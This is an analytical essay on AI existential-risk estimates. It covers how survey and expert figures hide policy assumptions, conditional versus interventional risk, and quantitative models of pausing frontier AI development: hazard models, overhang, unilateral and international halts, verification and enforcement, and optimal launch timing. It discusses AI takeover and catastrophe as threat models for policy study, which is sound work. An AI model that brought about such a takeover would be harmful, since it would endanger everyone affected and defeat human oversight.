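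AI Impacts ran its researcher survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general question and got a median of 10.0 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including published polls. If so, a chatbot's answer is not an independent check on the figure. The general question also doesn't specify what policy the estimate assumes.

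Individual estimates have the same gap. Hubinger's post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), gives ">10% within the next decade", with a deadline but no assumption about policy. The summary published with Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) added "without proper safeguards", which turns what looks like an overall risk into something closer to a baseline risk. Hubinger may have meant a baseline risk, but the post doesn't make that clear.

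An estimate's conditions can also get lost when others report it. In a lecture in November, Paul Christiano said that developing AI "along the most rapid trajectory" would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". He then gave an overall chance of "maybe 20 percent" that, within a year, misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to go about life normally. The coin flip had no deadline and applied only to the fastest possible development. But *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) opened by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so".

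Lists of estimates mix conditions too. A version of PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* describes Hinton's figure as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years "if unregulated". Its note on Christiano's figure refers to what happens "when you get to human-level AI", and it gives no condition for Amodei's. Averaging the figures in such a list therefore doesn't give the risk under any particular set of conditions.

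In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. He meant the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which includes outcomes that people survive. He started from a rough expert view that AI had an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. If all of the AI risk comes from such systems, his estimate implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if somebody builds them.

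Ord also explained that his estimates assume people will take the dangers more seriously as they grow and spend more on reducing them. If he had assumed business as usual, he wrote, his estimates would have been substantially higher, but they would have overstated the actual chance of catastrophe. He put the total existential risk at one in six, and suggested it would be about one in three under business as usual. He did not give a separate business-as-usual figure for AI. If the same doubling applied, it would be about 20 percent, so people who quote Ord's one in ten as the risk of carrying on as before may be understating his view by half.

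### Ten percent with restraint and without it

An overall risk of ten percent is compatible with opposite views about policy. If a forecaster thinks restraint has a 50 percent chance of happening, the overall risk is the average of the risk with restraint and the risk without it, and many pairs of numbers average to ten percent. For now, the two numbers are assumed to be the risk if someone imposed restraint and the risk if someone ruled it out.

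| Risk with restraint | Risk without restraint | Effect of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | Saves 16 points |
| 10% | 10% | Saves nothing |
| 14% | 6% | Costs 8 points |

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent with restraint and 18 percent without it should strongly favor restraint. Someone who puts it at 10 percent either way may think that a pause would only postpone the same danger, and has no reason to give anything up for one. Someone who puts it at 14 percent with restraint and 6 percent without, perhaps because they expect careful developers to stop and reckless ones to carry on, should oppose restraint out of concern about catastrophe. If they all think restraint is as likely as not, all three would answer ten percent to the general question in the researcher survey.

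The relation between the numbers is simple. Let *R* be the overall risk and *q* the chance of restraint, with *p*₀ and *p*₁ again the risks without and with the policy. Then

*R* = *q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀,

which rearranges to

*p*₀ = *R* + *q* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁).

The baseline risk is the overall risk plus the chance of restraint times the amount restraint would reduce the risk. The two risks are nearly the same if restraint is unlikely or does very little, but they can be far apart if a forecaster confidently expects effective restraint. For example, someone who is 90 percent sure of strict regulation and thinks the risk would then be 5 percent could give an overall risk of ten percent while believing that the risk without regulation is 55 percent.

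The researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed about the direction of the effect as well as its size. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, if any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 38 percent faster and 27 percent the current speed. Optimism depends on AI's benefits as well as its dangers, so some who chose faster progress may have accepted a higher risk in exchange for the benefits. Still, anyone citing the survey in favour of a pause would need to account for the slightly larger share who chose faster progress. Respondents agreed more on safety research, which 70 percent thought society should prioritise more.

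### Counting the same safeguards twice

Suppose a legislator hears that experts put the overall risk at ten percent, considers that tolerable and votes against a licensing law. If the experts reached ten percent partly because they expected such a law, their estimate doesn't show that the risk would be tolerable without it. In the 2 and 18 case, with licensing as the restraint, blocking the law raises the risk to 18 percent.

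The same mistake can weaken the case for restraint. A campaigner might take the ten percent as the risk without a treaty, expect the treaty to lower it to two percent, and claim a benefit of eight points. But the ten percent forecast already includes a 50 percent chance of a treaty, so the risk without one is eighteen percent and the treaty's benefit is sixteen points. Eight points is how far the overall risk would fall if the treaty went from a 50 percent chance to a certainty.

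Policymakers should be especially careful with risk estimates that depend on forecasts of their own behaviour. A citizen deciding how worried to be can sensibly include the chance that Congress will act, but Congress cannot use that chance as a reason not to act. If every government takes the overall estimate as evidence that others will deal with the problem, the regulation that kept the estimate down may never be passed.

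The economic model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the risk if no one tried to reduce it, which Jones sets at 1 percent over about a decade. This differs from the risk under current conditions, because companies already do some safety work. Jones mentions the survey medians of 5 or 10 percent as evidence that experts take the risk seriously, but those medians may already assume a great deal of future effort to reduce it. If that effort helps, a model that used one of them in place of the 1 percent would start from too low a risk and understate the benefit of the first dollars spent.

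### A pause that happens and a pause that someone causes

A forecaster could honestly estimate the risk both with and without a pause in AI development and still mislead a government. The risk in futures where a pause happens can differ from the risk if a government causes one, because pauses are more likely in some futures than in others. Governments might be most willing to stop AI development after a frightening accident, which would suggest that the systems are harder to control than people had hoped. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than other patients because they are sicker to begin with, so their higher death rate doesn't show that intensive care is harmful.

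Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and in 45 of them a serious accident reveals that advanced AI is hard to control. Suppose also that a pause lowers the risk in all 100, but governments usually pause only after an accident.

| | Futures | Futures with a pause | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 45 | 40 | 24% | 17% |
| No serious accident | 55 | 10 | 4% | 2% |

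Fifty of the 100 futures contain a pause. Of these, 40 have a 17 percent risk and 10 have a 2 percent risk, which averages to 14 percent. Of the 50 futures without a pause, 5 have a 24 percent risk and 45 have a 4 percent risk, which averages to 6 percent. The forecaster therefore puts the risk at 14 percent with a pause, 6 percent without one, and ten percent overall.

These are the same numbers as in the case where restraint raises the risk by eight points, but here a pause lowers the risk in every future. The risk would be 8.75 percent if governments paused in all 100 futures and 13 percent if they paused in none. Pausing therefore reduces it by a little over four points, but someone who subtracted the forecaster's two conditional figures would conclude that pausing increases the risk.

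The bias can also go the other way, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Governments that trust one another and have competent regulators may be more likely to agree on a pause, and they would probably also handle AI better without one. Futures with a pause would then be safer partly because of who was in charge, so comparing them with futures without one would overstate the pause's effect.

Statisticians who follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl write P(catastrophe | pause) for the risk in futures where a pause happens and P(catastrophe | do(pause)) for the risk if someone intervenes to bring one about. A policy-maker needs the second, and can ask for it in plain language by having forecasters imagine that a lottery decides whether the United States and China sign a particular agreement next month. The lottery's result does not depend on whether there has just been an accident or on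 how well the governments get along, so any difference in risk between the two results must come from the agreement.

### Whether anyone can make such estimates

Many people will doubt that forecasters can answer a question like that. Lohn (2026) observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that forecasters have little empirical evidence even for unconditional estimates. No worldwide pause in AI development has ever happened, so nobody has a record of predicting the effects of one.

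Inconsistencies in the survey answers give a more specific reason for doubt. Researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment from loss of control gave a median of ten percent, while those asked about AI advances in general gave five, even though the general question includes loss of control. Adding a limit of 100 years to the general question left the median at five. Assuming that AI able to outperform humans at all tasks will exist should, if anything, have raised the answers, but the mean was lower than for the general question. Different groups answered the three extinction questions, so no individual contradicted themselves on those, but no consistent set of probabilities fits the answers as a whole. If small changes in wording affect the answers more than the conditions do, the difference between two conditional estimates may be mostly noise.

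This is a good reason to distrust exact figures, but every policy recommendation still depends on such a comparison. Even someone who opposes any pause on grounds of danger must think that it would lower the risk very little or raise it. If governments leave developers alone until there is solid evidence that restraint helps, they are in practice estimating the risk reduction as zero, with no better evidence than there is for the other estimates.

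A decision often needs much less precision than the figures suggest. If a pause has drawbacks equivalent to three percentage points of risk, it is worthwhile when the risk is 2 percent with a pause and 18 percent without one, and also when the figures are 5 and 15. A forecaster who cannot tell these pairs apart can still recommend the pause, but does need to distinguish them from 10 and 10, where a pause would not change the risk. Some errors also matter less in a comparison. A forecaster whose probabilities are all twice too high would say 4 and 36 instead of 2 and 18, but would still be right that a pause lowers the risk and by what proportion.

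When experts split as evenly as they did on the speed of AI progress, the hardest thing to establish is whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. A survey that asked each expert for the risk with a specified agreement and the risk without it would at least show where they disagree. Two researchers who both say ten percent might find that one expects 2 percent with the agreement and 18 percent without it, while the other expects 14 percent with it and 6 percent without. They should then be arguing about how developers would respond to the agreement.

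## Whether a pause lowers the risk

The case for a pause depends on whether it would make the world safer overall, including well after development resumes. A pause could fail to do this if developers learned nothing during it and took the same risks a year later, or if it created new dangers, for instance by letting a more careless developer get ahead.

### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

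In 2014, Bostrom distinguished two ways a technology can be dangerous. State hazard grows with each month that a system of a given capability exists, because its many working copies have more chances to do something irreversible. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. Mountaineers face both kinds, since thin air harms them more the longer they stay near the summit, while their chance of a fall depends on how far they climb.

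A pause stops step hazard only while it lasts. If developers then take the same step knowing no more than before, they have only postponed the danger. State hazard continues throughout because the existing systems keep running, so a pause in which nobody learns anything looks slightly worse than no pause. Gaining safety knowledge can make a pause worthwhile: better ways to train systems to do what people want, to see what is happening inside them, and to test them.

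The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combined these elements in a model. The hazard in any month, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*⁻ˢ.

Here *h* is the state hazard at the current capability level, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, *v* is how fast capability grows, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause sets *v* to zero. Safety research raises *S*, and each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves both kinds of hazard at the current capability level and every later one.

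The model covers the 18 months that developers working at full speed would need to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Gan took that figure, and the other judgments the model needs, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The group's worked example gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, and about 40 percent under a policy in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treated that policy as if it were a 12-month pause and calculated that, for the pause to cut the probability from 75 percent to 40, safety research at its usual scale has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month.

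The benefit of a year's pause is therefore an assumption of the model. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, and Gan says the scenario's numbers are not estimates. The model is useful for working out what else follows if this assumption is right, and how wrong it could be before a pause stopped helping.

### The ten percent case

The first step is to convert ten percent into a cumulative hazard, because hazards, unlike probabilities, add up over time. A cumulative hazard *H* gives a probability of 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ, so ten percent corresponds to *H* = 0.105.

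If a 12-month pause begins at the start of the 18 months and safety research cuts the later hazard by 8.3 percent a month, 36 percent of that hazard remains, or 0.0375. State hazard during the pause adds about 0.0013, because the first systems in the scenario are not very dangerous. The total of 0.039 corresponds to a probability of 3.8 percent. If nobody learns anything during the pause and computing power doesn't grow, the later hazard stays at 0.105, the year of waiting adds 0.002, and the risk rises from 10 percent to 10.2 percent.

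Gan reran the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent in an appendix and had the pause cut the hazard in the same proportion each time. The appendix does not print these two probabilities, but they rest on the same scaling. So do the results for less productive safety research:

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's fitted value | Risk after a 12-month pause, from a baseline of 10% |
|---|---|
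| The same | 3.8% |
| Half | 6.2% |
| A quarter | 8.0% |
| Zero | 10.2% |

The possible gain from an early pause is about thirty times the possible loss, and the pause would break even if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as the fitted estimate implies. Considering only these mechanisms, this is a strong argument for an early pause, even for readers who don't have much faith in alignment research.

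The case for an early pause requires that the early systems be fairly safe. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a pause at the start adds time for safety research while the systems are fairly safe and most of the danger is still ahead. A pause near the end prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, and little of the later danger remains for that research to reduce. At the usual scale of safety research, a further month of delay increases the risk from month 15.9 onwards. The case for simply stopping at current systems is therefore weaker for anyone who thinks that existing AI is already close to causing a catastrophe, unless the most dangerous systems are also switched off.

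The risk also depends on what developers do during the pause. If they move the computing power that had gone into making models more capable to safety research, learning runs about twice as fast and the risk falls to 1.2 percent. If they use all their computing power to serve customers, learning runs at half speed and the risk falls only to 6.2 percent. Gan also tried ten versions of the model, some with weaker research or with knowledge that fades as systems change. A year's pause with extra safety research lowered the risk in all of them, to between 0.6 and 6 percent on the ten percent scale.

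### Could faster progress be safer?

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress can lower the total risk. If humanity is going to pass through a series of dangerous technologies anyway, going faster means spending less time with each, which reduces state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. They add that because richer people have more to lose, they will give up more consumption for safety, so growth also leads society to spend on reducing the danger sooner.

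The first part of the argument holds in Gan's model when safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that requires 25 percent of computing power for safety research and leaves 7.7 percent, instead of the usual 50, for making models more capable. The rule stretches the 18 months to 30, so each level of capability lasts longer. Without useful safety research, a ten percent risk rises to 11.6 percent, but at the fitted productivity of safety research it falls to 1.4 percent. The disagreement is therefore about where safety knowledge comes from. Slowing down lowers the risk if that knowledge comes with time, but it also delays the protection if the knowledge comes mostly with wealth or more advanced technology.

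AI safety probably depends on both. Researchers in 2015 could not have learned much about the failures of today's models, and Amodei argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. This could be a reason to postpone a pause until models are more helpful. Gan tested this and found that an immediate pause still does best even if research becomes three times as productive over the period. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what people learn early on also stops being useful for later systems. In that case, the best time to start is month 9.2, which lowers the risk from 75 percent to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. That gain is small, and it depends on stopping at the right moment during a very fast acceleration.

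### Computing power that accumulates

Developers would probably keep buying chips during a pause. When it ended, they could train much larger models and advance very quickly, a problem often called overhang. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could have this effect once the agreement ends.

In Gan's model, if nobody learns anything, accumulated computing power changes an early pause from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. Computing power doubles every six months, so developers who resume after a year have four times as much as when they stopped. They then spend less time at the later, more dangerous levels, which reduces state hazard by more than the year of waiting added. A ten percent risk falls to about 8.8 percent. The same pause starting in month 15 raises the ten percent risk to about 12.5 percent, because much more dangerous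 systems already exist during the wait.

This result depends on assuming that doubling the speed only doubles the step hazard per month. In practice, a developer in a hurry tests each model less and may train the next one before anyone understands the last, so rushing probably makes each step more dangerous. Gan acknowledges that catching up faster could then add risk. When safety research does work, the risk is lower after a slow restart even in Gan's figures. With a baseline risk of 75 percent, a year of waiting with extra safety research leaves a 15 percent risk if developers resume at the old pace, and 20 percent if they start about six weeks later and use as large a share of their computing power as before.

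A rule holding developers to their earlier pace when they restart would address overhang, the burst of progress that computing power built up during a pause could allow. After a year's pause, a developer would need only an eighth of its computing power to keep that pace, instead of the half it needed before, and could use the rest for safety research or customers. An agreement could also limit the supply of new chips. Overhang is a good objection to a pause that simply expires, but a weaker one to a pause with a plan for the restart.

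### One company

Anthropic has tried a small version of unilateral restraint. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's stock market debut raised $81 billion, Amodei announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay runs from November to January and is mainly meant to improve the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

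The resulting delay in the arrival of dangerous AI is much shorter than six weeks. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed only pretraining and continued its other research. If the whole industry stopped for six weeks at the start of Gan's scenario, a ten percent risk would fall by about one percentage point. A three-day delay would lower it by less than a tenth of a point.

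Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve future models. This could matter more than the training delay if it continued, though it sounds more modest. Lifland estimates that it would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates a 37-day delay for superintelligence. The delay is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed to 85.

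A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which a count of days leaves out. In Gan's terms, this raises *S*, which helps every developer if Anthropic publishes what it learns. Better security also makes it harder for a less careful developer to steal the model.

A complete stop by one company can delay the frontier only by its lead over the next company, unless others follow. Amodei believes they often do. He writes that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. That is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, but a company that pauses gives up its position, and a competitor gains by not copying it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI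 companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes intense competitive pressure on every company and every country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

### One country

A national government can stop all its companies at once, which ends the race among them but not the race with foreign companies. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and the AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months. The United States might therefore be able to pause for about that long before falling behind.

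A second paper by Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why the time available may be longer. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader. When the leader stops, it produces no new ideas, and the follower slows down as it gets closer. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind, initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader, and takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The 12-month figure is again the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan inferred the 81 percent from it.

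If both countries race at full speed, the global risk in this model is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with extra safety research, cuts it to 29 percent. If both pause for 12 months, the risk is 27 percent. If the model is scaled so that the race carries a ten percent risk, the risks for the two pauses become about 2.2 and 2.0 percent. So the follower's participation adds little within the first year. An agreement is valuable mainly because it lets the pause continue after a leader pausing alone would have lost its lead.

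That conclusion depends heavily on what happens when the first country finishes. Gan's main version assumes that the danger from both countries then ends, perhaps because the first country uses its AI to defend everyone. If the second country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a risk of 79 percent, compared with 7 percent in the main version. A country that pauses alone to build AI safely is therefore relying on its safe AI to protect the world from another country's unsafe AI. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for this kind of defence, but nobody has tested that with AI this capable.

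Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and later resume in a worse position. The objection is fair if the pause lasts long enough for a careless rival to take the lead. The pausing country would then have lost its influence over how the most dangerous systems are built, and its companies might restart in a panic. The objection is weaker if the pause ends sooner, because the companies would resume with more safety knowledge and some of their lead left.

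In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead should be measured by computing power rather than by the few months its research is ahead. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and as AI improves, more computing power increasingly means more AI researchers and workers. On this view, the United States could let China draw close in capability and still pull away later. Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail. For example, China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, or controls on chip exports might break down.

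A government can also make a longer pause possible by protecting its companies' secrets. If the follower learned from Gan's leader half as quickly, the leader could pause for 15 months instead of 12, and the risk would fall from 29 percent to 18 percent. This is a second reason to value the security work that Anthropic said was one purpose of its delay.

Some domestic slowdowns do harm when a rival is racing. Gan examined a rule that makes companies do their research with models from many months earlier, which is similar to Amodei's waiting period but much stricter. In Gan's analysis, the rule lowers the leader's own risk from 75 percent to 68 percent but raises the global risk from 80 percent to 87 percent, because it delays progress most at the end, when capability is high and the follower can catch up. An early halt avoids this problem. Spreading the delay out, as Larsen and Dean (2026)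 propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also avoids it to a lesser extent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on the computing power used for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

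### A verified international halt

The best-known design for a pause is MIRI's proposal, in which Scher and colleagues call for an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban the largest training runs and any research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could still use today's safe AI applications. Because the parties don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and verify what their owners use them for. Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that new methods of developing AI could weaken it.

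In Gan's model, a 36-month pause by both countries lowers the risk from 80 percent to 2.3 percent, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger. Keeping both countries in the agreement for that long would be difficult, because each would gain by secretly advancing while the other waits.

Gan's account of how long countries would keep to a pause starts from the response window, the time a country has to react before another country's secret advance succeeds. Inspectors find violations at some average rate. If they find one in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheating country gains nothing. A shorter window therefore requires more inspection. The agreement lasts only while the inspection needed to deter cheating costs each country less than it gains from cooperating.

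The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. The follower's computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. It needs 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. In Gan's example the agreement needs at least 6.9 months of warning, which lasts until month 18.9. The date is sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
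|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

These dates suit neither MIRI's open-ended halt nor the AI Futures Project's preferred plan, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. But the dates depend on computing power continuing to grow. An agreement that stopped countries from adding chips would push the dates back or remove them, and inspectors who already track every chip could enforce the limit. Gan also assumes that briefly overtaking a paused rival is very valuable. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead during the pause, but the leader still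 finishes first after the scheduled restart. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

An agreement is harder to sustain at a ten percent risk than at the much higher risks MIRI expects. In Gan's example of an agreement that lasts 18.9 months, governments believe that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and a joint pause 10 percent. Suppose they instead believe that a race carries 10 percent, a joint pause 4 percent, and an advance by one country alone 7 percent. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, cooperation is worth less, cheating is more tempting, and the agreement needs over 30 months of warning, when only 12 are available. It never begins unless inspection costs less than about 40 percent of what Gan assumes. Gan similarly finds that at a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

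The result also depends on how much governments want to control the technology. In Gan's example, governments value full control four times as much as survival apart from that control, and Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of that ratio. If they valued survival ten times as highly as in the example, about 10.6 months of warning would be enough for the agreement to begin, even in the ten percent case. Persuading governments to care more about their citizens' survival, relative to beating each other, may help an agreement as much as persuading them that the risk is higher.

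### A pause that never ends

A pause agreement strong enough to hold could also stay in force too long. Matthew Barnett has warned that a pause might become indefinite and sacrifice far more benefits than its supporters have in mind. Governments could keep raising the standard of proof, and inspectors would have an interest in keeping their agency alive. People who have grown used to living without superintelligence may never be satisfied that it is safe.

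Jones's figures can be used to estimate how likely a pause must be to become permanent before it is worse than going ahead. In the case with a halved death rate, using AI at once with a ten percent risk was worth 412 units and never using it 325. A one-year pause that lowers the risk to 4 percent is worth about 437 if it ends on time. The pause is therefore better than going ahead unless the chance that it becomes permanent is more than about one in five. If the pause lowers the risk by only a percentage point or two, even a small chance of permanence could make it the worse choice.

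Gan's model of agreements suggests that a pause would collapse early rather than become permanent, at least between rival powers. Every participant gains by breaking the agreement, the temptation grows as chips accumulate, and companies with billions invested in data centres will press for a restart. A pause is more likely to become permanent if one authority controls all the world's chips and has no competitor. Setting a date when the agreement expires unless governments renew it can reduce that risk, but an automatic end also brings back the problem of a sudden restart.

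### War and surveillance

Any pause needs a way to deal with a country that refuses to join or secretly breaks the rules. Attacking that country's data centres could start a nuclear war. The main reply is that the leading powers can enforce a pause on each other without using force. In Gan's example, the only punishment for cheating is that the other side resumes development, and this deters cheating even if inspectors have just a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time. But the threat to resume has to be believable. If governments think a race would almost certainly kill everyone, the country that discovers a violation would rather keep waiting, and its rival knows that. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, Gan's leader can't make a credible threat until safety research has been under way for about six months.

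The threat of restarting AI development would also not deter a small country outside the agreement, because it had no prospect of winning a race. The coalition would have to deny it chips, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force. But a race could also lead to war, because a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence has a motive to attack first. Whether a halt makes war more or less likely therefore depends on how many countries join at the beginning.

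The surveillance needed to enforce a pause is easier to limit at first than later. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which inspectors can find and monitor without watching ordinary people. As researchers get the same capability from fewer chips, inspectors must look at smaller and smaller clusters, and a ban on research means monitoring what scientists study and publish. A few years of inspecting data centres would not create a police state where none exists, but a halt lasting decades, while the necessary hardware shrank to the size of an office server, might come close. The people who ran such a halt would hold a great deal of power over everyone else.

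## Tractability and how long a delay is worth

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If superintelligence could cure both, every year of delay would mean tens of millions of deaths that could have been prevented, and a pause would have to lower the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh those deaths. Technical tractability is how much the risk falls for a given amount of safety work or time. Political tractability is how much a given amount of effort raises the chance that governments or companies adopt a policy and keep it. Someone deciding how long a pause should last needs to estimate technical tractability, and someone deciding whether to campaign for one needs to estimate both.

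### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if the only aim is to give the people now alive as many years of life as possible. Future generations count for nothing in the calculation. The simplest version of his model has four parts:

- *P* is the probability that a launch would kill everyone. It falls as safety work advances.
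- *r* is the continuous rate at which *P* falls. If safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). A yearly cut of 10 percent gives an *r* of 0.105, and a cut of 50 percent gives 0.693.
- *m*₀ is ordinary mortality before the launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40 a year, because the average person has about 40 years left.
- *m*₁ is mortality after a successful launch. He sets it at 1/1400 a year, roughly the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, on the assumption that medicine would keep everyone that healthy.

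If people had to choose between launching at once and never launching, a launch would lengthen the average life at any risk below 97 percent, since even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years. With the option to wait, the answer is much less extreme. Let *A* be the share of people still alive after a wait of length *t*, which is *e* to the power −*m*₀*t*. The average person's expected remaining life is then

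(1 − *A*)/*m*₀ + *A* × (1 − *P*)/*m*₁.

The first term is the time people live while waiting. The second is the long life that the survivors get if the launch succeeds.

Waiting a little longer raises the chance of a successful launch at the rate *rP*. Meanwhile people die at the rate *m*₀, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − *P* at the long life. But the waiting time is also time lived, and a year of it is worth 1/1400 of a long life, so *m*₁ comes off the cost. Setting the derivative of the expected life to zero gives the same result. People should wait as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and launch when

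*rP* = *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

Solving for *P* gives the level of risk at which to launch, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

With an initial risk of 10 percent, the right-hand side of the rule is 0.0218, so a year's delay does as much harm as adding about 2.2 percentage points of risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, a year's delay lowers it by only about one point, and the best choice is to launch at once. At 50 percent a year, the risk initially falls by about seven points a year. The fall slows to 2.2 points a year after 1.6 years, when the risk is down to 3.4 percent, and that is the best time to launch. At 90 percent a year, the best delay is about one year, and the risk at launch is 1 percent. Delay becomes worthwhile when safety work removes roughly 20 percent of the risk each year.

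The same rule reproduces the delays Bostrom published for initial risks of 5 and 20 percent. His table has no column for 10 percent, so the middle column here comes from his formula.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 10% | Initial risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 8.1 months |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
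| 99% | 5.9 months | 7.7 months | 9.5 months |

The delay worth taking is shorter when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. At an initial risk of ten percent, the longest delay the formula gives is about 19 months, when safety work removes around 45 percent of the risk each year.

The level of risk at which to launch doesn't depend on the date of the calculation, so each year of progress on safety brings the launch closer. A commenter on the paper worried that anyone who repeated the calculation a year later would get the same delay again, and so would never launch, but that would happen only if the safety work had achieved nothing.

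Gan's fitted estimate is that a year of safety research removes about 64 percent of the later hazard. In Bostrom's model, that implies a delay of 1.4 years, and no delay would be worthwhile if research were less than about a fifth as productive. The threshold for Gan's early pause is lower, at a fiftieth, because Gan counts only catastrophes and leaves out deaths from other causes during the pause.

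### When to pause

Gan and Bostrom also differ on when a pause would do the most good. Gan's results favour stopping early. Bostrom would move quickly until developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, then pause before they deploy it widely. He expects safety progress to be fastest at that point, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In his more elaborate model, safety progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, then fast for about a year. It then returns to its pace from before the system existed, and eventually almost stops. The best pause in this model usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

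When to end a delay depends on how fast the risk is falling, regardless of how much it has already fallen. Suppose a ten percent risk falls at a rate of 90 percent a year for four months and 10 percent a year after that. The best delay is then exactly four months, even though the remaining risk is 4.6 percent.

The disagreement about timing depends on whether a system is dangerous before its launch. In Bostrom's basic model, all the AI risk comes at launch, so a finished system does no harm while researchers test it. In Gan's model, danger builds up as soon as very capable systems exist. Bostrom allows that such systems might make the world more dangerous before launch, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and says this would shorten the best pause. Anyone who doubts that a company could keep such a system under control during months of testing should prefer to stop earlier.

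### How far the result depends on the inputs

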